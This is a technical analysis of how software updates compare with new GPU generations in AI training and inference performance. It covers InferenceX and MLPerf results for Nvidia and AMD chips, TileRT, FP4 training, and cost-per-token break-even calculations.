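Small differences in the rules can affect such a comparison. Nvidia's first DeepSeek entry included a warm-up phase, in which the engine compiled some of its kernels before the timed test. AMD had not realized the rules allowed this. The two companies and SemiAnalysis agreed to ban warm-up and make the test up to five times as long, so that compilation would have less effect on the average.

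*InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) expanded the benchmark to nearly 1,000 GPUs in February 2026. It includes large deployments with separate GPUs for prefill and decode. It covers six Nvidia products from the previous four years, so it leaves out the A100.

### Reading a throughput and interactivity curve

Each InferenceX run gives one point on a graph, with interactivity on the horizontal axis and throughput per GPU on the vertical axis. SemiAnalysis keeps only the points that no other point beats on both measures and joins them into a curve called the Pareto frontier. In one example from SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), raising interactivity from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut throughput from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second per GPU.

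A software update rarely raises every point on the curve by the same factor. Suppose a decode step on one GPU takes 8 milliseconds plus 0.2 milliseconds for each request in the batch, and an update cuts the fixed 8 milliseconds to 4. The table shows how many requests can share a batch at each speed target, assuming memory does not run out.

| Tokens per second per user | Batch, old software | Batch, new software | Total tokens per second, old | Total tokens per second, new | Gain |
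|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 160 | 180 | 4,000 | 4,500 | 1.13x |
| 50 | 60 | 80 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 1.33x |
| 100 | 10 | 30 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3x |
| 125 | not possible | 20 | – | 2,500 | – |

A vendor could truthfully advertise this update as "up to 3x," but a service running at 25 tokens per second per user would gain only 13%. At 125 tokens per second, no speedup can be calculated because the old software could not reach that speed. Other updates, such as an engine that uses memory more efficiently, help most at the opposite end of the curve, where batches are large.

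Patel and colleagues found that a typical company selling access to DeepSeek-R1 in early 2026 delivered around 35 tokens per second per user. Gains at speeds of 100 or more matter mainly to customers who pay extra for speed.

Hardware comparisons also depend on the operating point. At 60 tokens per second per user, each GPU in a GB200 rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in an eight-GPU server. At 130 tokens per second per user, the GB200 had almost no advantage, because the batches were small enough for one server to handle well.

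### October 2025 to February 2026

In the first four months of InferenceX, the H200's performance did not improve in one test, while the B200's throughput doubled at some interactivity levels. The table lists the main changes that Patel and colleagues reported.

| GPU | Engine and model | Period | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200, one server | TensorRT-LLM, DeepSeek-R1 | October to February | None |
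| B200 | SGLang, DeepSeek-R1 in FP4 and FP8 | October to February | About 2x at some interactivity levels |
| GB200 NVL72 | TensorRT-LLM with separate prefill, DeepSeek-R1 | Just over a month | 20% higher maximum |
| AMD MI355X | SGLang, DeepSeek-R1 in FP4 | December to January | Almost 2x at equal interactivity |
| Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | vLLM 0.11.2 to 0.13.0, gpt-oss-120b | Two vLLM releases apart | Steady increase, no figure given |

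Patel and colleagues say the H200 plateaued because its software was good from the start and already ran close to the theoretical peak for this workload, though they do not give a percentage. By October 2025, Hopper had been on the market for about three years, and Nvidia had spent much of that time tuning TensorRT-LLM for it.

The last row of the table shows that Hopper GPUs could still improve with a different engine and model. The H200 also gained in larger deployments, such as the cluster where vLLM's throughput for DeepSeek models rose 1.5x. The plateau therefore applies to a mature engine running one model on one server, and H200 owners with other setups could still benefit from updates.

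The contrast with the B200 also reflects a difference in engines. Patel and colleagues found that TensorRT-LLM remained well ahead of SGLang on the B200 when both used separate GPUs for prefill and decode. Part of SGLang's doubling was probably catch-up, and a B200 owner who already used TensorRT-LLM would have gained less. Most of the doubling seems to have come before the new year, because the same article describes the B200's gains with SGLang as minor over less than two months around December and January.

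The B200's throughput rose in both the FP4 and the FP8 tests, so a switch to a smaller number format does not explain the improvement. Patel and colleagues suggest a specific cause only for the GB200, where the kernels that exchange data between experts on different GPUs were probably maturing.

The AMD results show why a benchmark has to record exact software versions. Until about January 2026, many AMD runs used private versions of the company's software, so Patel and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with later ones. On the MI325X, some improvements from AMD's own version of vLLM had apparently not reached the official release, so users who switched to it could have lost speed.

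### Nvidia's figures for Blackwell inference

Nvidia published several larger gains for Blackwell in 2026. Each is a maximum, and they refer to different measures and operating points.

| System and workload | Period | Measure | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, DeepSeek-R1 in FP4 | October 2025 to January 2026 | Tokens per GPU | 2.8x |
| GB200, DeepSeek-R1, 1,024-token prompts and answers | October 2025 to January 2026 | Tokens per megawatt | 4x |
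| GB200, low-latency workloads | Four months | "Performance" | 5x |
| Blackwell, DeepSeek V4 | One month in 2026 | Performance per watt | 5x |

Nvidia used the same number format at both dates and credits the 2.8x gain to three kinds of change in TensorRT-LLM, all of which raise utilization. Programmatic dependent launch lets the GPU start setting up the next kernel before the current one finishes, which removes the kind of fixed delay that matters most with small batches. New low-level kernels use Blackwell's Tensor Cores more fully. Nvidia also rewrote the exchange of data between experts to remove an extra copy on the receiving GPU.

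In July 2026, Nvidia presented a 4x gain in tokens per megawatt on the same system and model over the same months. *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Continues To Set World Records for MoE Pre-Training* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that Nvidia had added 38 major optimizations. If all 38 had contributed equally, each would have raised tokens per megawatt by about 3.7%.

The 4x and 2.8x figures are hard to reconcile, because a 2.8x gain in output per GPU would produce a 4x gain in output per megawatt only if power use fell by 30%. More likely, Nvidia chose different points on the curve or different versions of the January software for the two figures. Nvidia separately reported gains of up to 5x for low-latency work on the GB200 over four months, which also suggests that the largest gains came at high interactivity.

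The same announcement mentions more than 250,000 configurations and 1.4 million GPU-hours of testing. Mujtaba describes the configurations as simulated. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia doubles down on AI factories* (2026) presents them as validation of the gains and credits the 4x result to CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs. A single 72-GPU rack would take more than two years to supply that many GPU-hours, so few customers could have repeated this search. They can still benefit from its results, and Nvidia says over 90% of the optimizations also apply to other AI models.

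Performance on new models can improve even faster, as it did in MLPerf. Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* reports up to 5x better performance per watt on DeepSeek V4 within a month. Nvidia elsewhere reports the same factor as a cut in cost per token. If both figures describe the same software work, they measure the same gain and should not be multiplied. Such a large gain in a month probably means the first code for the new model left much of the GPU idle.

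### New versions and new settings

An owner can get more output from the same GPU by installing a new version of an engine or by changing the settings of the version already installed. Gains from settings may have been available all along. They also depend on the model, the GPU and the traffic, so they do not arrive automatically with an update.

Results for gpt-oss-120b on the B200 combine the two. Nvidia reports three stages at about 100 tokens per second per user:

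| Stage in 2025 | Tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|
| Model launch, August 5 | About 6,000 |
| First InferenceMAX results | About 10,000 |
| Nvidia's best result, October 9 | About 30,000 |

Improvements to TensorRT-LLM account for the step to 10,000, a gain of about 1.7x. The next 3x involved faster code, but Nvidia also distributed attention and experts across GPUs in a new way, ran more requests at once than the benchmark's limit of 64, and added speculative decoding with a newly released draft model. Nvidia attributes the 30,000 figure to the new parallel layouts in one passage and to speculative decoding in another, so their separate contributions are unclear. Only operators with enough traffic to fill the larger batches could get the full 5x.

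In a December post about NIM, its packaged software for serving models, Nvidia (2026) measures the effect of settings more directly. AI agents searched for improved settings for each model and kept those that measurements confirmed were better. The baseline was the default configuration of an open-source engine, with the same model weights, number and type of GPUs, maximum text length and split of the model across GPUs.

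The tuned version had to deliver the first token within 10 seconds on average and then average at most 20 milliseconds between tokens, or at least 50 tokens per second per user. According to an AI-generated summary at the top of the post, output per GPU rose by a geometric mean of 1.39x across 37 open models on the B200, H200 and GB300. The largest gain on the H200 was 2.01x, for Gemma 4 26B. Llama 3.1 8B gained 1.96x on the GB300.

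Nvidia says it also held precision constant, but this seems to refer to the model's stored weights. The agents could change the number format of the KV cache, and the summary lists an 8-bit cache and 8-bit inputs to the experts among the techniques used. Some of the 1.39x may therefore come from lower precision. Speculative decoding also contributed, especially for mixture-of-experts models on the H200.

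The H200's 2.01x gain in the NIM tests is consistent with its plateau in InferenceX, because the InferenceX runs started with settings that Nvidia had already tuned, while the NIM tests started with defaults. An H200 owner who has never adjusted an engine may still gain a lot from tuning. Tuning can take weeks for each model, and Nvidia notes that teams may have to repeat the performance tests after an engine upgrade.

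### Training on the GB300

Blackwell's training speed also rose quickly after launch. The GB300 is a later version of the GB200 with Blackwell Ultra GPUs. On 256 of these GPUs, Nvidia's Megatron Core software trained DeepSeek-V3 at 1,088 TFLOPS per GPU in November 2025 and 1,648 in June 2026, a 1.51x gain, according to a slide that Mujtaba reproduces. Nvidia describes the period as six months and attributes the gain to software.

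Nvidia does not break the gain down by cause. In describing the workload, it emphasizes the exchange of tokens between experts, which training repeats in the forward and backward passes of every layer. Part of the gain may therefore come from making this exchange faster or overlapping it better with computation.

The gain is similar to the one on H100s in mid-2025, when the same model's training speed rose 46%, partly because of a better layout. The two results suggest that mixture-of-experts training still had room for improvement on both generations.

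Other training software gained far more on the GB300 because it started from a lower level. With JAX, a framework that originated at Google, speed rose nearly tenfold in six months to 1,025 TFLOPS per GPU, so it must have started only slightly above 100. Even then, JAX was 6% slower than Megatron Core had been in November. TorchTitan, PyTorch's own training software, became about six times as fast, but Mujtaba describes the baseline as a configuration without any optimizations, which few developers would have used to train a large model.

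PyTorch's *Enabling Up to 41% Faster Pre-Training* describes a smaller test, which trained DeepSeek-V3 with TorchTitan on B200s in Nebius's public cloud. Training ran up to 41% faster with MXFP8, an 8-bit format that gives each small block of numbers its own scale, and DeepEP, a library for exchanging tokens between experts. The B200 can multiply matrices up to twice as fast in MXFP8 as in BF16, so the speedup comes partly from lower precision and partly from better utilization. PyTorch published the recipes, so others can repeat the experiment.

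### TileRT and the speed of a single request

The largest recent gain in speed per user came from TileRT, an engine that handles only decode and gives up almost all batching. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis tested it on a server with eight B200s, using GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The table compares TileRT's FP8 results with the fastest earlier ones in the InferenceX dataset, in tokens per second per user.

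| Prompt and answer length | TileRT, FP8 | Fastest other engine, FP8 | Fastest other engine, any format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 and 1,024 tokens | 340 | 114 | 181 |
| 1,024 and 1,024 tokens | 494 | 136 | 256 |

With long prompts, the fastest FP8 result from another engine was on the newer B300, and the 181 tokens per second came from a GB300 rack using FP4, so neither ratio is strictly a same-hardware gain. But because other engines' FP8 results on the B200 were no faster than that B300 result, TileRT's advantage over them must be at least 3.0x.

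Ordinary engines are slow at this end of the curve because they run thousands of separate kernels one after another. With one user, each kernel does so little work that setup and synchronization take a large share of the time. CUDA Graphs reduce launch overhead, but the kernels remain separate, and each one loses the contents of on-chip memory when it ends.

TileRT compiles the whole decode computation in advance into a single kernel, which the CPU launches once and which then stays on the GPU. Different groups of warps load data, multiply matrices and communicate with other GPUs at the same time, passing intermediate results through on-chip memory. TileRT also assigns different work to different GPUs. In GLM-5.1's attention layers, one GPU selects the relevant earlier tokens and the other seven compute attention over them.

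This speed is still far below the hardware limit. Producing one token requires reading about 42 GB of weights in FP8, and eight B200s have a combined bandwidth of 64 TB/s. If bandwidth were the only limit, they could produce about 1,500 tokens per second without speculative decoding, three times TileRT's best result. SemiAnalysis attributes the gap mainly to delays. Memory bandwidth has grown two- to threefold with each GPU generation, but the delay before the first data arrive has not shrunk.

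The drawback is low total output. The tested version used all eight GPUs to serve one request at a time. With long prompts, it processed 160 tokens per second per GPU, counting prompt tokens. A GB300 system with 12 requests in progress processed about 240 per GPU while giving each user 154 tokens per second. An operator who wants the lowest cost per token would therefore keep a conventional engine.

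Companies can run TileRT alongside conventional vLLM servers, which process all the prompts, then send urgent requests to TileRT and the rest to ordinary decode servers. Z.ai and the electronics company Xiaomi already use TileRT for fast versions of their models. But supporting each new model design takes substantial engineering work, because a change to the attention method can invalidate much of the compiled schedule. By August 2026, TileRT's public version supported only GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

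### What is left on older GPUs

Some of Blackwell's improvements cannot transfer to older chips. Hopper has no FP4 arithmetic, and its standard servers connect only eight GPUs by NVLink, compared with 72 in a GB200 rack. The A100 also lacks FP8 and the asynchronous hardware that FlashAttention-3 requires.

Memory capacity can rule out other techniques. GLM-5 takes up about 744 GB in FP8, more than the 640 GB in a server with eight H100s. The model fits on eight H200s, whose combined bandwidth of 38.4 TB/s would allow about 900 tokens per second for one user. A single persistent kernel could therefore, in principle, speed up decode on the H200 too, although the InferenceX results for TileRT are from the B200.

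For the A100, much of the remaining potential lies in matrix sizes that Nvidia's libraries handle less well. *CUDA-L2* (2025) used a language model, trained by reinforcement learning, to write 16-bit matrix-multiplication kernels for 1,000 combinations of matrix dimensions on this GPU. The average speedup depended on the baseline:

| Baseline on the A100 | Average speedup of the AI-written kernels |
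|---|---|
| PyTorch's standard matrix multiplication | 22.0% |
| cuBLAS with the better of two data layouts | 19.2% |
| cuBLASLt, using the library's own choice of kernel | 16.8% |
| cuBLASLt, using the fastest of up to 100 candidates | 11.4% |

cuBLASLt is a more flexible part of Nvidia's cuBLAS library. About half of the advantage over PyTorch disappears when the user simply times Nvidia's existing kernels and picks the best one. The remaining 11.4% is the fairest estimate of what new code added, because the AI-written kernels were also selected for each matrix size.

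The effect on a whole model would be smaller. If matrix multiplication takes 63% of the running time, as estimated earlier for BF16 training on the H100, an 11.4% speedup makes the whole job about 7% faster. Large matrices would probably gain less than average, since good kernels already reach 80–90% of the chip's peak.

AI systems may still extend the useful life of older GPUs by reducing the human effort such work requires. Engineers have little reason to write a thousand specialized kernels for a chip from 2020, but an automated search can do so if it has a reliable test of speed and correctness. SemiAnalysis writes that AI coding agents speed up TileRT's tuning within known templates, but that new kinds of transformation still need expert judgment. A single large kernel also makes it hard for an agent to find the slow part, because standard profiling tools report times for separate kernels.

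### The end of software support

Nvidia eventually stops building new software for old GPUs. CUDA 13.0, released in August 2025, dropped support for the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta (V100) generations. V100 owners can still use CUDA 12 and programs built with it, but libraries built with CUDA 13 contain no code for their GPU.

CUDA 13.0 still supports the A100 but dropped the V100, which Nvidia introduced in 2017, and the Pascal-based P100, introduced in 2016. Those chips received new CUDA versions for about eight and nine years, respectively. Support of the same length would last until 2028 or 2029 for the A100 and 2030 or 2031 for the H100. This is a rough guide based on a single release, and Nvidia could choose a different schedule for chips that remain in wider use.

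Work on a GPU's performance can decline years before formal support ends. The first version of InferenceX, released when the A100 was five years old, already left that chip out. By August 2026, Nvidia had dropped the H100 from its tables of training speeds, little more than four years after announcing it. An engine may continue to run on such a GPU while its developers test and tune new features on other hardware.

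New models can also be released in formats that suit newer chips. For example, InferenceX tests gpt-oss-120b with 4-bit weights. These weights save memory on an A100, but the GPU has to convert them to a format its Tensor Cores support before multiplying, so it doesn't get the higher peak arithmetic speed that FP4 gives a Blackwell GPU.

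## How software gains compare with a new hardware generation

A GPU's owner can also get more performance by buying a newer model. A generation gain is the ratio of a new GPU model's performance to its predecessor's on the same workload. Each such figure needs to include the date of the software used on each chip, because software updates can speed up both chips after launch.

### The H100 and the A100 in November 2022

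The H100 made its MLPerf Training debut in round v2.1. Nvidia published three figures for performance per GPU, each the largest gain on any task:

| Comparison | Largest gain |
|---|---|
| H100 in v2.1 over the first A100 result | 6.7x |
| H100 in v2.1 over the A100 in v2.1 | 2.6x |
| A100 in v2.1 over the first A100 result | 2.5x |

These three maximums almost certainly come from the same task. On any single task, the first gain is the product of the other two. The largest possible product is 2.6 × 2.5, or 6.5, though it could be just under 6.8 if both figures were rounded down. A task can therefore reach 6.7x only if both of its other gains are at or very near their maximums. That task was probably BERT, because the A100 had improved most on it by the previous round and Nvidia singled it out as a model on which the H100 excelled.

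Dividing 6.7 by 2.5 gives the H100 a lead of about 2.7x over the A100 of its day, which agrees with Nvidia's 2.6x after rounding. Because the two gains multiply, their logarithms show how much each contributed:

A100 improvement's share = ln 2.5 ÷ ln 6.7 = 0.92 ÷ 1.90 = 48%

Over the 28 months between the two rounds, improvements on the A100 thus contributed nearly as much as the move to the H100. But some of the 2.5x probably came from the faster memory of the 80 GB A100. If the memory contributed 1.31x, the most it could have, software contributed 1.9x, or about a third of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. BERT is also a favorable case for software.

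The 2.7x lead falls between the H100's 1.6x advantage in memory bandwidth and its 3.2x advantage in peak 16-bit throughput. The H100's peak FP8 throughput is 6.3x the A100's peak 16-bit throughput.

Even at its debut, the H100's gain over the A100 depended partly on new software. Nvidia used FP8 for BERT on the H100 and reports a 37% improvement from Transformer Engine, a library that converts a model's inputs to FP8 and runs the matching kernels. If this means 37% more speed, the H100 would have been only about 1.9x as fast as the A100 without the library, not far above the bandwidth ratio.

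A faster chip can lose a larger share of its time to the same delays. In Mask R-CNN, Nvidia removed more of the points where the CPU and GPU waited for each other. This made training 25–30% faster on 32 H100s but had little effect on A100s, which took longer over each step and so spent a smaller share of their time waiting for the CPU.

The H100's measured lead also depends on which A100 system it is compared with. Silverton Consulting's *NVIDIA H100 vs. A100 GPUs in MLPERF Training* (2022) compared H100 entries with A100 entries that used the same number of GPUs. Three of the A100 entries came from the server maker HPE. The H100's lead ranged from 1.60x to 3.80x across four tasks and averaged 2.25x. The highest figure is well above Nvidia's own maximum of 2.6x, probably because Nvidia had tuned its A100 entry better than HPE had.

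By June 2023, Nvidia put the H100's lead over the A100 at up to 3.1x, compared with 2.6x earlier. New H100 software explains nearly all of the increase, because BERT had become 17% faster on the H100 in the meantime, enough to raise the lead from 2.6x to 3.0x. The comparison still used A100 results from November 2022, so it left out any later A100 improvements, which would have reduced the lead.

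### How the GB200's lead over the H100 grew

The GB200 improved faster relative to the H100. The table shows results for pretraining Llama 3.1 405B on 512 GPUs. Nvidia gives the two v5.0 times, and the v5.1 times are calculated from the leads it reported after that round.

| GPU and round | Number format | Training time (minutes) | Lead over the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, v5.0 (June 2025) | FP8 | 269 | – |
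| GB200, v5.0 (June 2025) | FP8 | 121 | 2.2x |
| GB200, v5.1 (November 2025) | FP4 | About 84 | 3.2x |
| GB300, v5.1 (November 2025) | FP4 | About 64 | 4.2x |

The GB200's lead over the H100 grew from 2.2x to 3.2x in five months without a change of GPU. Nvidia attributes a gain of up to 1.4x on the GB200 to FP4 training and other software improvements. All the leads use the same H100 entry from v5.0, so only the 2.2x compares both chips in the same round.

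Nvidia also reported that the GB300 was 1.9x as fast as the GB200 had been in the previous round. Most of that gain came from software, because both chips had new code in v5.1. Within that round, the GB300 was 1.3x as fast as the GB200 (4.2 divided by 3.2). Lambda's *MLPerf Training v5.1* reports a similar lead of 27% for the cloud company's own GB300 system.

According to Nvidia, the GB300's lead over the GB200 had reached up to 1.6x on some tasks by June 2026. The company credits the GB300's higher power budget and larger memory. The extra memory helped with a new software technique that records a whole training step as one CUDA graph. The graph uses more memory, and the GB300 could hold it without discarding intermediate results and recalculating them. A software improvement can therefore widen the gap between two chips even when both can run it.

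Some updates help both generations about equally. After v5.0, Nvidia tested newer software by fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on eight GPUs. The software made H200s 10% faster and GB200s 8% faster, so the GB200's lead fell by about 2%, to 2.1x. In the official v5.0 results, the GB200 was 2.5x as fast as the H100 had been in its last result, from November 2024. The GB200's lead over the H200 was smaller because the H200 has more memory than the H100 and was running newer software.

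### Why FP4 training needed new hardware and new software

Blackwell's Tensor Cores can multiply FP4 numbers at twice the rate of FP8 numbers. Hopper has no FP4 arithmetic, so no update could give the H100 the same increase in peak speed. But the hardware alone was not enough, since Nvidia still trained Llama 3.1 405B in FP8 in v5.0 even though the GB200 already supported FP4.

Nvidia says that for v5.1 it had to add FP4 support to cuBLAS, Transformer Engine and Megatron-Core and find a training method that preserved accuracy. A 4-bit number can take at most 16 different values, so rounding errors are much larger than in FP8. Nvidia used its own format, NVFP4. In its tests, models trained in NVFP4 reached the same accuracy with fewer tokens than models trained in MXFP4, an industry-standard format. Nvidia also switched back to FP8 for the last few training iterations, a step it calls "healing."

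MLPerf measures the time taken to reach a target quality, so the 1.4x speedup already accounts for any extra training steps that FP4 required. If FP4 exactly doubled the speed of some operations and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law implies that those operations had taken 57% of the FP8 training time.

The gain was smaller for a smaller model. Lambda trained Llama 3.1 8B on eight B200s in both formats and found FP4 13% faster on average over ten trials. Lambda describes this kind of model as limited by memory bandwidth. If so, faster arithmetic would help it less.

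FP4 training, which arrived after the GB200 did, was a same-hardware gain for people who already owned a GB200 and part of the generation gain for those choosing between it and an H100. The later 3.2x lead already includes the 1.4x gain from FP4, so multiplying the two to estimate total progress would count that gain twice.

Nvidia's fastest result in v5.1 combines this gain with a larger cluster. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 10 minutes on 5,120 Blackwell GPUs, 2.7x as fast as the previous Blackwell record on 2,496. The additional GPUs contributed a factor of about 2.05, and higher output per GPU contributed a factor of 1.3. Between clusters of nearly equal size, with 2,496 and 2,560 GPUs, output per GPU rose 42%.

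### Software and generation gains side by side

The gain from a new hardware generation varies as much between workloads in inference as in training. In MLPerf Inference v5.0, eight B200s ran Llama 2 70B 3.0x as fast as eight H200s in the server scenario and 2.8x as fast offline. They were 2.1x as fast on Mixtral 8x7B and 1.6x as fast on the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. Nvidia used FP4 on the B200 for the two language models but does not list it for Stable Diffusion XL, which may partly explain the smaller gain.

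Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, entered MLPerf Training in November 2026. Nvidia (2026) reports that it was 1.4x to 2x as fast per GPU as the GB300 on seven tasks, with a geometric mean of about 1.6x. The largest gain was on DeepSeek-V3, which trained in 4.14 minutes on 1,024 Rubin GPUs and 8.03 minutes on 1,024 GB300s.

The table compares software gains on a single GPU model with gains from moving to a newer one. Each row that compares generations uses results for both chips from the same MLPerf round.

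| GPU | Workload | Period or round | Gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same hardware** | | | | |
| A100 (partly from faster memory) | Training, probably BERT | July 2020 to November 2022 | 2.5x | Nvidia |
| H100 | GPT-3 training in FP8 | January to December 2024 | 1.34x | Patel and Nishball |
| H100 | Llama 2 70B inference | March 2024 to April 2025 | Up to 1.5x | Nvidia |
| GB200 | Llama 3.1 405B training, FP8 to FP4 | June to November 2025 | Up to 1.4x | Nvidia |
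| GB300 | DeepSeek-V3 training | Three months to June 2026 | 1.3x | Nvidia |
| **New generation or model** | | | | |
| A100 to H100 | Training, probably BERT | November 2022 | 2.6x | Nvidia |
| H100 to GB200 | Llama 3.1 405B training | June 2025 | 2.2x | Nvidia |
| H200 to B200 | Llama 2 70B inference | April 2025 | 2.8x–3.0x | Nvidia |
| GB200 to GB300 | Llama 3.1 405B training | November 2025 | 1.3x | Calculated from Nvidia |
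| GB300 to Rubin | Seven training tasks | November 2026 | 1.4x–2x | Nvidia |

A year of good software work has usually raised performance less than a new hardware generation, but about as much as a mid-generation update such as the GB300. On Llama 2 70B inference, software raised the H100's performance 1.5x, while the B200 had 3.0x the performance of the H200. On a logarithmic scale, the software gain was 37% as large as the hardware gain.

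The GB300's gain came from many small improvements. Nvidia attributes more than 8% to whole-step CUDA graphs and fused kernels, 5% to routing tokens between experts, 8% to overlapping communication with arithmetic, and 4% to dividing the model's layers more evenly. Multiplied together, these account for the 1.27x rise from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOPS per GPU. The graphs and fused kernels sped up a smaller model, GPT-OSS 20B, by much more, 93%.

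### Which comparisons are valid

To measure the gain from a new hardware generation, the old and new chips should run the same model on the same number of GPUs, with well-tuned software of the same date. Nvidia's figures of 6.7x for the H100 and 4.2x for the GB300 compare new software on a new chip with old software on an old one, so they don't isolate the gain from either hardware or software. Such figures are useful only to an owner who has not updated the old system's software since the baseline date.

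Even results from the same round can understate a new chip's eventual lead, because developers have had less time to optimize its software. After submitting its Rubin results, Nvidia reran three of the seven tasks with newer software and got faster times. Comparisons can also overstate the lead when a company stops submitting improved results for its older chip.

Comparisons between whole systems need to account for the number of GPUs. Nvidia reports that a GB200 NVL72 rack had up to 30x the throughput of an eight-GPU H200 server on Llama 3.1 405B inference. The rack has nine times as many GPUs, and the gain per GPU was 3.4x.

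Inference ratios also depend on how fast each user receives text. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that Rubin was 95% faster than the GB300 in September 2026, and that software had raised Nvidia's results by up to 1.6x since April. But Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that Rubin has up to 30x the GB300's throughput per megawatt on AI agents' coding tasks.

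A result from MLPerf Endpoints, a newer benchmark that includes such tasks, shows how ratios can become so large. Nvidia (2026) reports that Rubin delivers over 10x the GB300's throughput per kilowatt on the model Kimi K3 when each user must receive at least 50 tokens per second. The provisional entry behind this figure used 32 Rubin GPUs to handle 1,024 requests at once, while 48 GB300s handled 48.

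Rubin produced about 1,294 tokens per second per GPU and the GB300 about 46, a ratio of 28x. The ratio per kilowatt is 11x because the entries list 2.5 times as much power for each Rubin GPU. The GB300 was handling only one request per GPU, so it was probably near its maximum speed per user, where its total throughput is very low. The ratio could be much smaller for a service that can accept slower text, which would need a comparison at that slower speed.

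### What software cannot supply

A chip's peak throughput limits how much software can speed it up. For Llama 3.1 405B, Patel and Nishball measured an FP8 MFU of about 43% on H100s, or roughly 850 TFLOPS per GPU. Perfect software could therefore speed up training by at most 2.3x. If 80–90% of peak is the practical limit, the maximum speedup is 1.9x to 2.1x.

In its first MLPerf Training round, v5.0, the GB200 reached up to 1,960 TFLOPS on this model. The H100's theoretical FP8 peak is 1,979 TFLOPS, so its software would have to use the Tensor Cores on almost every cycle to match that. FP4 has since moved the GB200 further ahead.

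A new generation can also add features that raise performance but are not reflected in peak throughput, such as the GB200 rack's 72-GPU NVLink network. For its largest v5.0 run, Nvidia spread each copy of Llama 3.1 405B over 64 GPUs by splitting matrices four ways, each text's tokens two ways and the layers eight ways. All communication within a copy stayed on NVLink, and only the gradients exchanged between the 39 copies had to leave the racks.

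The same layout would span eight H100 servers, so some of the traffic within each copy would have to use the slower network between servers. Software can hide part of this traffic by running arithmetic at the same time, but it cannot make the connections faster. Once the communication is fully hidden, improving it further does not speed up training.

Memory is another limit that software can only partly work around. Llama 2 70B fits on a single Blackwell GPU during fine-tuning, so GPUs do not have to split the model and exchange its intermediate results. Nvidia made it fit by storing some of those results in FP8 instead of BF16, but it also needed Blackwell's larger memory. On older GPUs with less memory, software can split the model more efficiently or recalculate discarded values, but both take time.

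### When a GB200 is worth its higher cost

Patel and Nishball estimate that a large cloud company paid about $250,000 for an eight-GPU H100 server in 2025, including networking and storage, and $3.9 million for a GB200 rack. That is about $31,000 and $54,000 per GPU. Including electricity and other running costs, they estimate that the GB200's total cost of ownership per GPU is 1.6x the H100's.

The GB200 is cheaper per token if it is more than 1.6x as fast. Let *r* be its current lead, *h* the H100's future software gain and *g* the GB200's. Then

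relative cost per token = 1.6 × *h* ÷ (*r* × *g*)

A result below one favors the GB200. The next table starts with its 2.2x lead in v5.0.

| H100 software gain | GB200 software gain | New GB200 lead | GB200's cost per token relative to the H100's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2.2x | 0.73 |
| 1.1x | None | 2.0x | 0.80 |
| 1.375x | None | 1.6x | 1.00 |
| 1.57x | None | 1.4x | 1.14 |
| None | 1.4x | 3.1x | 0.52 |
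| 1.375x | 1.4x | 2.2x | 0.71 |

If the GB200 did not improve, an H100 gain of 1.375x would eliminate the GB200's cost advantage, and a gain of 1.57x, the same as in H100 BF16 training during 2024, would make the H100 cheaper. If both chips improve by about the same factor, their relative cost stays almost the same.

The actual results were closest to the fifth row. H100 training speeds for large models hardly changed after 2024, while the GB200 gained from FP4. Nvidia used public rental prices and the GB200's 3.2x lead to calculate that the GB200 delivered almost twice the H100's training performance per dollar. This implies a rental price ratio slightly above 1.6, close to the ratio of ownership costs. For a developer who cannot use FP4 without harming the model, the lead is 2.2x, which gives 1.4x the performance per dollar at the same cost ratio.

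This calculation suits a buyer choosing between two new systems. Someone who already owns H100s has spent most of the money and can recover only their resale value. Replacing them saves only the future running costs and whatever the old GPUs would sell for. If those savings equal a share *k* of the H100's full ownership cost, the break-even lead is

*r* = 1.6 ÷ *k*

If *k* is one half, for example, the GB200 has to be 3.2x as fast as the H100 to break even, which is its lead in v5.1. A further 10% software gain on the H100 would raise the break-even point to 3.5x the H100's old speed. It can therefore make sense to buy GB200s for new capacity while continuing to run existing H100s.

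A data center that has run out of power faces a different choice, because it can add new GPUs only by removing old ones. A GB200 chip draws 1,200 watts, 1.7x the H100's 700. Counting only the chips' power, the GB200's output per watt was 1.3x the H100's in v5.0 and almost 1.9x in v5.1. A software update that raised the H100's output about 1.3x without increasing its power use would have canceled the GB200's initial advantage.

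Downtime also raises the break-even speedup. Patel and Nishball reported in August 2025 that the GB200 rack's internal NVLink connections were still unreliable and that no company had yet completed a very large training run on the system. If failures reduced a GB200's useful time by 10% relative to an H100's, it would have to be 1.8x as fast as the H100 while running to cost the same per token. Better diagnostic software could recover some of the lost time, but a benchmark that times only uninterrupted runs would not show the improvement.

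## Separating software from hardware in trend estimates

AI companies replace their chips and update their software over the same years, so estimating how much each contributed to performance gains requires separating their effects.

### The four-way test

The cleanest method is to run old and new software on both old and new hardware. The table gives invented results for one workload.

| | Old software | New software | Software gain |
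|---|---|---|---|
| Old hardware | 100 | 180 | 1.8x |
| New hardware | 240 | 600 | 2.5x |
| Hardware gain | 2.4x | 3.3x | 6x for both |

The total gain is 6x in either order, but the split between software and hardware depends on which change comes first, and neither order is more correct. If the software update comes first, software accounts for 1.8x and hardware for 3.3x. If the new hardware comes first, hardware accounts for 2.4x and software for 2.5x.

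The order matters because the two changes reinforce each other. If they were independent, the combined result would be 100 × 1.8 × 2.4, or 432. The actual result is 1.39 times as high, perhaps because the new software uses circuits that only the new chip has.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides this extra gain by averaging each factor's contribution over every possible order. Because the gains multiply, the average is taken in logarithms, which is the same as a geometric mean:

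software = √(1.8 × 2.5) = 2.1x

hardware = √(2.4 × 3.33) = 2.8x

The two results multiply to 6x, and software's share of the total is 42% on a logarithmic scale.

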